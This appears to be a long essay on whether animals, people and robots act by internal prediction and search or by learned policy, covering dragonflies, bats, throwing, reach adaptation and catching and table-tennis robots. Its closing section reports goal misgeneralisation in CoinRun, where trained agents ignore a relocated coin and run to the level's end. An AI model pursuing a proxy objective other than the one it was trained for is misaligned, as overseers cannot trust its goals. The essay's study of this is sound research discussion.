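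The delay between seeing and moving makes it possible to test whether a dragonfly moves its head by prediction or in reaction to what it sees. A dragonfly takes about 50 milliseconds to respond when its prey swerves. If its body turned at 200 degrees per second and its head moved only in response to what the eye sees, the image would slip by 10 degrees before any correction began. If the head turns the opposite way at the same time as the body, the slip cannot have caused the correction, because the image has not slipped yet.

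Mischiati and colleagues reported anticipatory head movements of this kind in *Nature*. *Internal models and the neural control of prey interception*, the abstract of a University of Cambridge talk on dragonfly hunting, attributes them to two kinds of internal model. A forward model predicts the result of a movement, and an inverse model works out which movement would produce a desired result. Together they keep the prey's image steady as both the dragonfly and the prey move.

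A reflex could explain part of this. If sensors in the dragonfly's body register a turn as it happens, the head can turn back almost at once without any prediction, much as human eyes do when the head moves. A reflex less easily explains how the head compensates for the prey's movement, because no sensor in the dragonfly's body registers where the prey is about to go. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where the team worked, describes the dragonfly as using models of its own body and of the prey's anticipated movement. It says the dragonfly combines prediction with reaction, so visual feedback can still help it respond to an unexpected swerve.

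*Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* reaches a similar conclusion about a vertebrate. The results best fit a predator that separately forecasts its own motion and the target's. The fish would estimate the target's motion by subtracting its own movement from the relative motion it sees.

### Bats and hidden targets

A hunting bat has less information, because it gets an echo only after each call. Salles, Diebold and Moss (2021) report in *Bat target tracking strategies for prey interception* that a searching big brown bat calls every 107.5 milliseconds and, at its average speed of 4.2 metres per second, flies 45 centimetres between calls. In the final attack the interval falls to 6.5 milliseconds and the distance to less than 3 centimetres. A bat that aimed at the source of the last echo would aim at a place the insect had already left.

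In an experiment published in 2020, the same researchers trained bats to sit on a platform and track a target that moved sideways in front of them. They measured how often each bat called and where it pointed its head, and therefore its sonar beam. They compared predictive with non-predictive models of the tracking. The model that reproduced the bats' aim estimated the target's velocity from five successive echoes and added a fixed offset of 6.2 degrees.

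The researchers also hid the target behind a barrier for part of its path. A bat that responds only to the current echo should lose the target when the echoes stop, or keep pointing at the place where it vanished. The bats instead kept tracking the target along the hidden stretch. That rules out moment-to-moment reaction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is sophisticated. A bat that kept turning its head at the same speed would also follow a steadily moving target behind a short barrier.

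The bats called more often when the target suddenly changed speed. In this kind of violated-expectation test, an animal that responds specially to a movement that breaks the earlier pattern must have kept some record of that pattern. *Bats can predict the future, researchers discover* (2020), a release from Johns Hopkins University, extends the findings to any animal that tracks moving sounds, and to blind people who find their way with clicks and cane taps, but an experiment with perched bats doesn't support such a broad claim.

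Cadigan, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of violated expectation in *Unpredictable prey motion shapes behavior across time scales*. A motor pulled a mealworm towards each of three bats along a three-metre path. In 304 trials the worm came straight in. In the other 557 it reversed direction between one and two metres from the bat, in one of ten ways. Earlier trials, in which the motor ran but the worm stayed still, had taught the bats not to rely on the motor's noise. When the worm reversed, the bats produced more of their calls in rapid bursts and waited until it was closer before switching to the very fast calling that precedes capture.

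Cadigan and colleagues conclude that the bats were gathering more information because they couldn't predict the worm's position. The worm reversed in nearly two-thirds of all trials, so a reversal in itself can't have been very surprising, but the conditions were in random order and the bats could not know whether or when one would come. *A responsivity theory of call timing patterns in bat echolocation* points out that the bursts appeared over a wide range of distances in both kinds of trial, and that a failed prediction doesn't explain their internal rhythm. Prediction error may help determine when a bat changes its calling, while some other process shapes the bursts. The later switch to capture calling fits the prediction account better, though a bat that delayed the switch whenever the echoes had recently become irregular would behave in much the same way.

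### What the predictions require

The internal models in these experiments could be very simple. The perched bat would only need to store a velocity from recent echoes and carry it forward until new ones arrive. *Realizing the gravity of the simulation* uses the term "internal model of gravity" for whatever in the nervous system produces people's predictions of how things move under gravity, so a learned habit of moving sooner when an object approaches from above would qualify. The astronauts knew they were weightless, but this didn't correct their timing. If they had been working from an equation they could consult, they could have set gravity to zero.

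Researchers sometimes use the word "predict" even more loosely. Cadigan and colleagues list robber flies among the animals that gather information over time to predict where a target will be, but Fabian and colleagues' feedback rule explains how a robber fly intercepts its target without any such prediction.

These experiments also give no sign that the animals search among possible actions. Earlier research found that a pursuing bat's flight path is close to the one that minimises the time to capture, given the insect's current position and velocity. Salles and colleagues note that the bat could produce such a path by cancelling changes in the direction of its head, without any model of the target. In their own proposal for flying bats, which does include a prediction, the bat estimates the target's velocity from five echoes, uses the estimate to aim its head, and turns its body to follow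 about a tenth of a second later. The two strategies produced similar paths in simulation, and only further experiments with free-flying bats can decide between them. If the predictive version is right, the bat represents where the insect is going and uses that to steer, but it computes a single aim at each moment and does not compare flight paths.

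## Learning a throw or a reach by trial and error

A fielder or a hunting bat usually gets one chance at each target, but someone who throws at the same target repeatedly can correct each throw by how far the last one fell short. The thrower can reach the solution to an equation this way without representing the equation internally.

### Correcting a throw by its miss

Suppose a woman throws a ball at 10 metres per second at a target 8 metres away. Ignoring the air and the height of her hand, the ball travels

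distance = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the launch speed, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, as before. For a distance of 8 metres the equation has two solutions, a flat throw at 25.9 degrees and a high lob at 64.1 degrees. The thrower knows none of this. She raises the angle by 2 degrees for every metre the ball falls short, and lowers it by 2 degrees for every metre it goes too far.

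| Throw | Angle, starting at 15° | Distance | Angle, starting at 70° | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0° | 5.10 m | 70.0° | 6.55 m |
| 2 | 20.8° | 6.77 m | 72.9° | 5.73 m |
| 3 | 23.3° | 7.40 m | 77.4° | 4.33 m |
| 4 | 24.5° | 7.69 m | 84.8° | 1.85 m |
| 5 | 25.1° | 7.83 m | 97.1° | 2.49 m behind her |

If she starts at 15 degrees, her angle approaches 25.9 degrees. Near that solution, each extra degree adds about 22 centimetres to the throw, so each correction removes about 44 per cent of the remaining error. The rule doesn't use launch speed, gravity or the sine function. She doesn't need to calculate how far a ball goes at a given angle, because she can throw it and see where it lands.

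This ignorance can be an advantage. If a headwind shortened every throw by 5 per cent, a thrower who had solved the equation for still air would land 40 centimetres short every time. A thrower who corrected her angle after each miss would settle at about 28 degrees without noticing that anything was different. But she has to learn each new distance by throwing. If the target moves back to 9 metres, her next throw lands a metre short, and after four corrections she is still 14 centimetres short. With the equation, she could have worked out the new angle, 31 degrees, before throwing. If she practised at many distances and remembered an angle for each, she would have a direct mapping from distance to angle, like the one amortised optimisation produces.

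If she starts at 70 degrees, the same rule increases the miss with each correction, because raising the angle above 45 degrees shortens the throw. She ends up throwing backwards. The rule depends on the assumption that a higher angle sends the ball further, which she has no way of checking. With the opposite assumption, she would have gone from 70 degrees to the lob at 64.1 degrees.

### The general method

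Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved that a procedure of this kind works even when the results are noisy. An experimenter sets some quantity to a level x and observes a response y that varies by chance. The average response at each level, M(x), is unknown, and the experimenter wants the level θ at which it equals a chosen value α. (Here θ can be any quantity, not only an angle.) After the nth trial the experimenter moves to

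xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ (α − yₙ)

where aₙ is the size of the step. In the throwing example, x is the angle, y is the distance, α is 8 metres and aₙ is always 2 degrees per metre.

Their main theorem has three conditions. The responses must stay within fixed bounds. The average response must never fall as x rises, and must be rising where it crosses α. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the procedure can reach θ from any starting point, but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the effects of chance die away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. The average squared distance from θ then tends to zero.

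The throw from 70 degrees breaks the condition that the average response must never fall. The thrower's fixed step would stop her angle from settling if her throws varied by chance. With a random scatter of about 30 centimetres, the angle would keep wandering by about 0.7 degrees around the solution.

Robbins and Monro applied the method to tests in which the experimenter learns only whether a subject responded. To find the dose at which half of a group of animals respond, an experimenter could lower the dose slightly after each response and raise it slightly after each failure. This works without any knowledge of how sensitivity varies between animals. Robbins and Monro called their conditions severe and did not claim that the method was efficient. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, follows the same scheme. The response is a noisy estimate of the slope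 of the training score, and the target value is zero.

Some reinforcement-learning methods use it to estimate how good a situation is. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The Bellman equation says that this value must equal the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the next reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. An agent can approximate the solution without knowing how likely each next situation is. After every step it replaces V(s) with

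V(s) + a [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets has the same role as the thrower's shortfall. If the agent keeps a separate value for each situation, visits every situation repeatedly and reduces its step size at a suitable rate, the values approach the solution for the policy it is following. An agent that compares these values before acting is closer to the 2019 definition of an optimiser than the thrower is, because the values rank its options.

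### A formula the cyclist does not know

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used cycling to argue that people know more than they can say. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that he might have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he kept his balance and still ride happily. He also offered a formula for what the cyclist does, which Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, quotes from a later book. To correct a lean, the cyclist must steer into a curve on the same side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. For a small lean α, measured in radians, the physics of a steady turn gives

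r = v² / (gα)

A lean of 5 degrees requires a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second, and about 116 metres at 10 metres per second.

Gourlay objects that cyclists do not follow any such rule. He cites Doyle, who found from wet tyre marks that, going into a fast turn, the front wheel first points briefly away from the turn. Most riders believe that they steer the way they want to go. This is good evidence that people misdescribe their own riding, but it concerns how a turn begins, whereas the formula describes the curve that balances a given lean. A cyclist in a steady turn satisfies the formula however she began the turn. In Quine's terms, the formula fits her riding, but that gives no reason to think it guides her. She could stay upright with a much simpler control rule, such as turning the handlebars according to how fast the bicycle is tipping. Gourlay suggests that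 calling the formula tacit knowledge only renames the problem, and on this point he seems right.

### Adjusting a reach

Cycling is hard to take apart in a laboratory, so researchers who study how people correct their movements mostly use reaching. A person reaches for a target without seeing her hand, guided by a cursor that a computer has rotated by, say, 30 degrees around the starting point. Over many trials her reaches drift the other way until the cursor lands close to the target. When the computer removes the rotation, she misses in the opposite direction for a while, an error known as an aftereffect. The standard model of this process, called motor adaptation, has one line:

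next adjustment = A × current adjustment + B × current error

A is the share of the adjustment that carries over from one trial to the next, and B is the share of the error that a person corrects. In an invented example, A is 0.98 and B is 0.1. A person facing a 30-degree rotation adjusts by 3 degrees after one trial and 5.6 after two. She eventually settles at 25 degrees, because there she forgets half a degree on each trial and corrects half a degree. If A were 1, this would be the thrower's rule.

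Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, measured adaptation while the shift in visual feedback changed at random, and found the same dynamics when the shift was constant. But the correction is proportional to the error only when the error is small. Wang, Avraham and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation*, note that it levels off for large errors. In simulations, this levelling off was enough to explain why people seem to learn more slowly when the disturbance varies a lot.

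People can also aim deliberately to one side. *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* therefore models the conscious aim and the unconscious (implicit) adjustment with separate equations and adds the results. The aim changes according to how far the movement missed the target, and the implicit adjustment changes according to how far the movement missed the aim. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, separated the two over five consecutive days and found that the implicit part still reached a plateau, so it did not replace deliberate aiming with practice.

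### The mirror test

The one-line model describes how errors change movements but doesn't specify what the brain changes. According to the prevailing theory, the brain corrects its forward model and then uses the improved predictions to plan. Alternatively, the error may change the policy directly, as it does for the thrower. The two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour when the cursor is rotated.

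Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong*, used mirror reversal to distinguish them. Suppose the target is straight ahead and the computer swaps left and right. A hand that strays 5 degrees to the right now moves the cursor 5 degrees to the left. A rule that corrects a tenth of the visible error sends the next reach further right, to 5.5 degrees, then to 6.05, and so on. As with the thrower who started at 70 degrees, the correction has the wrong sign. A person who learned a model of the reversed cursor and planned with it could find the right direction.

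In three experiments with 47 people, implicit adaptation under the mirror made errors larger. This alone doesn't rule out a forward model, because a crude one that could learn only a constant offset between hand and cursor would make the same mistake. The stronger evidence is how the adaptation developed over time and varied across targets. Hadjiosif and colleagues found this pattern consistent with direct policy learning but not with planning from an updated model. They accept that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the body, but claim that implicit adaptation doesn't work by planning with them.

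Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people "reach" by pushing on a handle that could not move, while a cursor followed a fixed path rotated away from the target. Participants adapted even though their hands stayed still and they knew to ignore the cursor. Szarka and colleagues take this as evidence that a prediction based on the outgoing motor command contributes to the error signal. If so, the learning process includes a prediction, but the resulting error could still change the policy directly. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, argue instead that the error is in the felt position of the hand, so researchers also disagree about which error drives the learning.

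The latest work suggests that "implicit adaptation" covers two processes. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, turned the cursor by a further half degree on each trial, up to 70 degrees, and waited 1.5 seconds after each reach before showing it. This delay nearly eliminates the automatic kind of adaptation, which they call recalibration. When they told people to stop compensating and reach straight for the target, the reaches were still 10 to 14 degrees off. The same people had shown almost no such aftereffect when the cursor turned by 70 degrees all at once.

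Wang, Lam and colleagues think that people blamed part of the slow drift on their own bodies and kept correcting for it. To test this, they described the coming rotation in detail to one group and told another only that repeated movements tend to become biased, then exposed both groups to the same rotation. Compared with the original experiment, the aftereffect was 6.4 degrees smaller in people told about the rotation and 9.2 degrees larger in people told about bias. If the aftereffect were only a habit built up by repeated aiming, what people were told should have made no difference.

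Two further experiments compared this process, called implicit aiming, with recalibration. To isolate recalibration, the experimenters showed people a cursor whose direction did not depend on their hand and told them to ignore it. When the disturbance came back after a break in training, implicit aiming returned faster than before, while recalibration returned more slowly. The adjustment due to implicit aiming dropped by 6.8 degrees after the first one-minute pause and only about 2 degrees after later ones, while recalibration lost about 4 degrees each time. A model that keeps separate memories for separate situations, and infers which one applies, reproduced the results for implicit aiming. A model that does not represent the situation reproduced the results for recalibration but not those for implicit aiming. The inference model could not be tested on recalibration, because it needs a cursor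 that depends on the hand.

Recalibration looks much like the thrower's rule, since it corrects errors automatically even when this harms performance. Implicit aiming seems to involve judging where an error came from, which is not part of the thrower's rule. The mirror results are therefore good evidence about one kind of implicit adaptation, but they may not apply to all of it.

### Finding the direction by practice

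A learner who corrects her errors in the wrong direction can still improve by varying what she does and repeating what works. *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* (Haith, 2026) proposes that people refine skills this way. In the model, each attempt is an average action plus a random variation. If the result is better than her recent average, the learner shifts the average action towards what she just did, and if it is worse, she shifts it away. The amount of variation changes by a similar rule.

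The thrower at 70 degrees misses by 1.4 metres. If she happens to try 72 degrees, she misses by 2.0 metres, and if she tries 68, she misses by 0.9 metres. Either result leads her to lower her average angle. She moves towards the lob at 64.1 degrees without ever knowing which way the angle affects the distance. This takes practice, because she has to discover which way to adjust from chance variations.

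Haith compared the model with people playing virtual skittles, in which players choose the angle and speed at which to release a tethered ball so that it swings round a post towards a pin. Among nine people, the average throw improved first, and the scatter then shrank more slowly and lined up with the combinations of angle and speed that worked. The model, scored by how close the ball came to the pin, followed nearly the same course. In another task, 13 people used both hands to control a cursor, which went sideways when they moved the left hand forwards or back. The model started with random movements and needed about 1,000 trials to get as good as people were at the outset. Haith attributes people's better start to their understanding of the task. When he started the model from their early movements, its later improvement closely matched theirs.

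The fit is impressive for such a simple rule, but Haith chose the learning rates to match the human timescale and assumed which scores people were trying to improve. eLife's editors called the evidence convincing, but said that the paper did not make clear when the framework offers insights or predictions that other frameworks do not, and that it fell short of a general theory. Even if the theory is right, it describes optimisation spread over thousands of attempts. On any single attempt, the model draws an action from its current policy without searching for the best one.

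### Optimal reaches and habitual muscles

Practice might still bring people to the best possible policy. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that the nervous system directs movement by optimal feedback control. On this theory, a person continually estimates the state of the body and responds according to a policy that minimises some quantity, usually a mixture of task errors and effort. If so, people should correct a disturbance only if it threatens the goal. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares this to steering a boat, where a gust calls for a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on open sea.

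*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* tested the theory with ten people who reached with both hands. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, a single cursor showed the average position of the two hands. On half the trials, a force pushed one hand to the side. The cost function was the sum of squared distance from the target, squared remaining speed and squared motor commands.

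The theory's prediction depends on effort growing with the square of the distance each hand moves. Suppose the force pushes one hand 2 centimetres off course, which moves the shared cursor by 1 centimetre. To bring the cursor back, the pushed hand can return 2 centimetres alone, which takes roughly 2² = 4 units of effort, or both hands can move 1 centimetre, which takes 1² + 1² = 2. So both hands should respond when they share a cursor, but only the pushed hand when each has its own. People changed their corrections as predicted. The weights in the cost function came from undisturbed reaches, so the responses to the push were an independent test of the theory. But the experimenter calculated the optimal policy, and the result doesn't show that participants did. They may have learned what worked, from this task or from years of two-handed tasks such as carrying trays.

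Aymar de Rugy, Gerald Loeb and Timothy Carroll concluded in a 2012 paper that muscle coordination is "habitual rather than optimal". They recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles and used it to compute, in real time, the force the wrist would produce, so they could change how the simulated wrist worked. When they simulated paralysis of one muscle, people increased the activity of all their muscles together, whereas an optimal controller would have relied on the muscles that could still help. When the researchers made one muscle's force unusually noisy, people went on using it. Real damage to a muscle did not change the habitual patterns either. The researchers suggested that the brain learns and recalls patterns that are good enough.

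Other measurements also fit the optimal account poorly. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* describes earlier work by Buchanan and Shreeve, who modelled 11 muscles at the elbow and five at the wrist. They tried several cost functions, including total muscle force and stress, but none reliably predicted which muscles people used. Errors in the assumed muscle properties could not explain the mismatch. However, the review *Neuromuscular control* reports that people use less muscle activity and energy as they learn new tasks, and that models which minimise effort predict many features of reaching and walking. It also reports that these models regularly underestimate how much people tense opposing muscles at the same time.

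A defender of optimal control can always look for a better cost function. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* lists candidates such as mechanical cost, metabolic cost and comfort, and finds no consensus on which to include. It also reports Loeb's objection that a cost makes no sense in a nervous system unless it is based on subjective feelings. This freedom to choose weakens the theory, because almost any movement is optimal under some cost function. The two-handed experiment avoids this problem by fixing the cost function before making the prediction.

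The two sets of results are compatible if people adjust the movement of the hand closely to the task but produce it with familiar combinations of muscles. A trial-and-error learner might well end up like this, because a wasted contraction takes a little extra effort but hardly affects whether the hand reaches its target, so the learner has little reason to change. More direct feedback can also help people get past habits of this kind. In *Developing new intermuscular coordination patterns through an electromyographic signal-guided training*, 10 of the 12 people screened could not activate two elbow muscles separately, even with a verbal tip. Those ten then trained with signals from their muscles and developed new patterns of coordination, while their habitual patterns stayed the same.

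## Robots that catch by calculation and by learned policy

The dispute about optimal movement has lasted so long partly because nobody can directly inspect the controller that moves a person's arm. With robots, engineers either wrote the controller or set up the training that produced it. In 2023, a team at Google gave one robot the same catching task under two very different controllers, so we can check how much we could have learned about each controller from the catches alone.

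In *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (Abeyruwan, Bewley and colleagues, 2023), the robot was a six-jointed arm that slid along a rail and used the head of a lacrosse stick as a net. A machine 3.9 metres away threw balls at a horizontal speed of 4.5 metres per second, leaving just under 0.9 seconds for each catch. Two fixed cameras tracked the ball, and software predicted its path from Newton's laws. Both controllers received this prediction but used it differently.

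### Planning during the flight

The first controller, the planner, chooses when to catch the ball and how to move the rail and the six joints. It looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

cost = λ × (time until the catch) + (squared acceleration, summed over the movement) + (penalty at the catch)

The engineers set λ, the weight given to each second of delay. The penalty at the catch grows if the net is far from the ball's predicted position, faces the wrong way, or moves across the ball's path. The plan must also keep every joint within its limits and bring the net to the ball within fixed tolerances.

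Searching through every possible movement would take too long, so the engineers considered only movements in which each joint accelerates at its limit for a while and then coasts. The planner then has only eight numbers to choose: the time of the catch, and a change of speed for the rail and for each joint. It starts with a candidate plan, solves a simpler problem that resembles the real one near that candidate, and uses the answer as the next candidate. A solution takes about 43 milliseconds on average, so the planner can find roughly twenty during one flight. The robot follows the latest solution while the planner computes the next one from a fresh estimate of the ball's path. After the catch, a scripted scooping movement slows the net and turns it upwards so that the ball stays in.

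This controller is an optimiser by the 2019 definition, though it is not a mesa-optimiser, because people wrote the search and the objective themselves.

### Learning before the flight

The second controller is a small neural network with 3,255 parameters. It takes the recent joint positions and the ball's predicted path as input and outputs a speed for each joint. Computing one action takes about 7 milliseconds. The engineers built no search into the network, and one this small has little room to learn to search.

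Training began in simulation. The procedure changed the weights at random, had the altered networks attempt catches, and shifted the weights in the direction that seemed to raise the reward. This resembles Haith's model of practice, except that it randomly varied the weights instead of the movement. The reward went up when the net came close to the ball, faced it properly and kept hold of it, and when the arm stayed within its limits. A reward for successful catches alone would have given an untrained network almost nothing to learn from. Training then continued on the real robot, where a sensor beside the net registered each catch.

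The planner lost less performance than the network when moved from simulation to hardware. The network needed 40 more rounds of training on the hardware, with 30 throws in each, to match the planner, and it eventually did slightly better. Both then caught about 80 to 85 per cent of the machine's throws, but their results differed more when the throws changed.

| | Planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
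| Usual machine throws | About 80–85% | About 80–85% |
| Faster throws (4.7 m/s) | Moderately worse | Fairly robust |
| Slower throws (4.1 m/s) | Robust | Much worse |
| Throws by hand | 68.9% of 196 | 2.0% of 150 |
| Side on which the arm catches | Left and right | Always right |

The machine sent 60 per cent of its balls to the right. Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect that the network first learned to catch on that side because doing so was rewarded more often, and then learned to reach balls on the left by sliding the whole arm along the rail.

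### Telling the two apart

Success rates on ordinary machine throws are not enough to tell which controller is running. Someone watching the arm would soon notice that one controller always catches on the right, but that wouldn't identify the mechanism, because a planner that penalised left-hand positions would do the same.

The hand throws are more revealing. The network caught only three balls out of 150, which looks like the failure of a system that has stored answers for a narrow range of problems. But the result depends on what the network had practised. Abeyruwan and colleagues say they could have trained it further on hand throws, but this would have taken too long. With that training, the policy might have passed the same test without any search.

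Another clue, though a weak one by itself, is that the planner got worse on faster throws. The team thought this was most likely because it couldn't compute quickly enough, which we would expect from a system that searches, but a shorter flight also leaves the arm less time to move. Looking for signs of prediction, as researchers did with bats, wouldn't distinguish the two controllers, because both receive a predicted path.

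Changing the objective would distinguish the planner from the network, as it did the two route programs. If an engineer raised λ, the planner would favour earlier catches from the next throw onwards, whereas the network would need a new reward and more training to do the same. But someone who only watches the catches can't run this test, because it requires access to the controller.

### A penalty on information

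Google's network failed when the throws changed. A learned policy can also fail when something irrelevant changes, such as the wall behind the ball. In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) tried to prevent this by making a policy use as little information as possible. Their inspiration was the gaze heuristic, which lets a fielder ignore most of what determines the ball's flight.

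Their policy works in two stages. One network turns each camera image, together with its own previous output, into eight internal variables. A second network chooses the robot's speed from those variables alone. Training minimises

β × (expected cost of the task) + (information that the internal variables carry about the state)

with the information added up over all time steps. The state consists of the robot's position and the ball's position and velocity. The information term is the mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight places. A variable that records the exact place carries three bits about it, one that records only the left or right half carries one bit, and one that has nothing to do with the ball carries none. A smaller β makes each bit more expensive relative to the task.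 Since the exact amount was hard to compute, another network estimated it. Pacelli and Majumdar tried several values of β and kept the policy with the lowest estimate among those that still performed well enough.

In a simple example, a simulated robot on a line has five steps to stop three metres from a wall, with lava beyond five metres. An ordinary learned policy reads the robot's position and drives straight to the target. The penalised policy first drives into the wall and then moves out to the target, so it needs little information about where it started. With an accurate sensor, the penalised policy's average score was 36, against 31 for the ordinary policy (lower is better). With the noisiest sensor, its score was still only 37, while the ordinary policy's rose to 172.

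The ball-catching test was also a simulation. The robot moved along a line and watched the ball against a red brick wall. Pacelli and Majumdar then added random noise to the camera images. The average distance between the robot and the ball at the end of the flight was as follows.

| Noise added to each pixel (standard deviation) | Ordinary policy | Penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
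| 0.10 | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.15 | 0.46 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.20 | 1.24 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.25 | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |

The penalised policy also did better against six of seven new walls. The exception was a reddish wall much like the one in training. It was far from immune, however, and missed by more than a metre on two of the others. (For one of these the paper prints a distance of 0.166 metres, but the cost beside it implies about 1.66.)

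These results don't show that the policy had discovered the gaze heuristic. The simulated ball always started from the same place at the same velocity, so it always ended up at the same spot, half a metre from the centre of the robot's range. Only the robot's starting position varied. A policy could therefore succeed without following the ball, by working out where the robot was and driving to the spot where the ball always ended up. This would be a shortcut like the one with the wall and the lava, and it would fail if the ball ended up somewhere else.

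A third experiment, in which a simulated arm picked up a mug, shows the limits of the method. When the mug appeared at unfamiliar angles, the ordinary policy's failure rate rose from 11 to 18 per cent and the penalised policy's from 9 to 13. When it appeared in unfamiliar places, both failed about 36 per cent of the time. The penalty helped somewhat when the change was in something the task doesn't require, such as the exact angle of a nearly round mug. It would probably not have helped Google's network with the hand throws, because a catcher can't ignore the path of the ball.

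### Catching robots since 2023

Newer robots often combine calculation with learning. Abeyruwan and colleagues had suggested planning the approach and letting a learned policy take over just before the catch. *CushionCatch* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) divides the work similarly on a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot calculates the ball's path, and an optimiser picks the time and posture for the catch. A network trained on 302 human demonstrations then supplies the yielding movement that absorbs the impact, while a second optimiser keeps the arm from hitting the ground or its own base. The robot caught about 93 per cent of balls in real tests.

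Other recent catching robots rely more on the learned policy. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a real robot arm used a policy trained only in simulation to catch a ping-pong ball on a plate. At one ramp setting it succeeded in all five attempts, while two rival policies never succeeded.

Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, attempted a harder task, in which a seated humanoid robot catches unfamiliar objects in a five-fingered hand using a single camera. In simulation, a teacher network practised with the exact position of each object. A student network then learned to copy the teacher from noisy positions and a one-second history. On the real robot, the student controlled the fingers directly and specified how the hand should move, while a conventional calculation converted the hand's movement into joint angles. The engineers gave the student no formula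 for the object's flight. The robot caught 14 of 36 underhand tosses and 13 of 36 overhand ones, with objects that included soft toys, a bowl and a bag of crisps. A person controlling a robot remotely made 3 catches in 44 attempts.

The comparison with planning had the opposite result from Google's. The planner that Shukla and colleagues used as a baseline caught less than 4 per cent of objects even in simulation, where it had their exact positions. Bouncing objects and closing fingers are much harder to model than a ball flying into a net. But Shukla and colleagues may have put less work into a baseline than Google put into its planner, so the result is weak evidence of how well planning could do.

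### Table-tennis robots

Table tennis requires similar timing, and engineers have combined calculation and learning in several ways to play it. *HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the strike and uses a learned policy to carry it out. Nine cameras track the ball, and a program predicts where and when it will cross a fixed vertical plane, allowing for drag and the bounce. Formulas then give the speed and direction the racket needs to send the ball to a chosen landing point on the other side. The learned policy moves the humanoid robot's 29 joints to deliver that stroke, in a style based on two recorded human swings. The robot returned 24 of 26 balls and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person.

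Su and colleagues call the calculating part a planner, but it calculates a single strike from formulas, so it is no more an optimiser than Demski's missile is. It always has the robot hit the ball at a fixed plane, never earlier, so human opponents have to avoid very short shots.

In *PACE*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the calculation during play with learned networks. One network uses recent ball positions to predict the highest point after the bounce, and another uses that prediction to control the arms and legs. Physics equations are used only in training, to train the predictor and supply the rewards. In simulation the robot successfully returned 94 per cent of a mixed set of 88,016 serves, and the policy also worked on a real humanoid. The designers gave the robot an internal model because they had found it hard to get a single network to both anticipate the ball and move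 the whole body.

Sony's robot Ace apparently doesn't use a separate predictor. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), cameras and other sensors measure the ball's position, speed and spin, and a policy trained entirely in simulation controls the arm. During training, a second network called a critic evaluated the policy's progress using perfect information, while the policy had only realistic sensor readings. Sony AI reports that the policy learned to anticipate the ball's path "without being told how".

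In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players but lost both its matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI's own later account, *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), lists wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026.

Ace's engineers found that their simulator slowed very fast balls too much, so on some extreme smashes, a return that lands on the table in simulation flies too far in reality. The policy seems to have adapted to the simulator's air resistance, much as the astronauts kept acting as if they were under Earth's gravity while in orbit. But the overshoot could come from either a mistaken prediction of where the ball will land or a habit of hitting such balls with a certain force. Researchers would have to look inside Ace's network to find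 out whether it represents the ball's future path.

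## A game agent trained to fetch a coin: what behaviour alone can show

Everyone knew the catching robots' task, and only their method was in doubt. When a network learns to play a video game from rewards, observers can also be wrong about its objective, even if they chose the reward.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many different ones as it needs.

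In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers call such cases goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was rewarded for in training.

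The number of coins collected is a poor guide to the objective, because a character running to the end of a level will bump into many coins on the way. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and carried on to the right after passing it.

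### The wall at the end of the level

In training, the goals "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "go right" all predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only when the level changes.

| Situation | "Get the coin" | "Go to the end wall" | "Go right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
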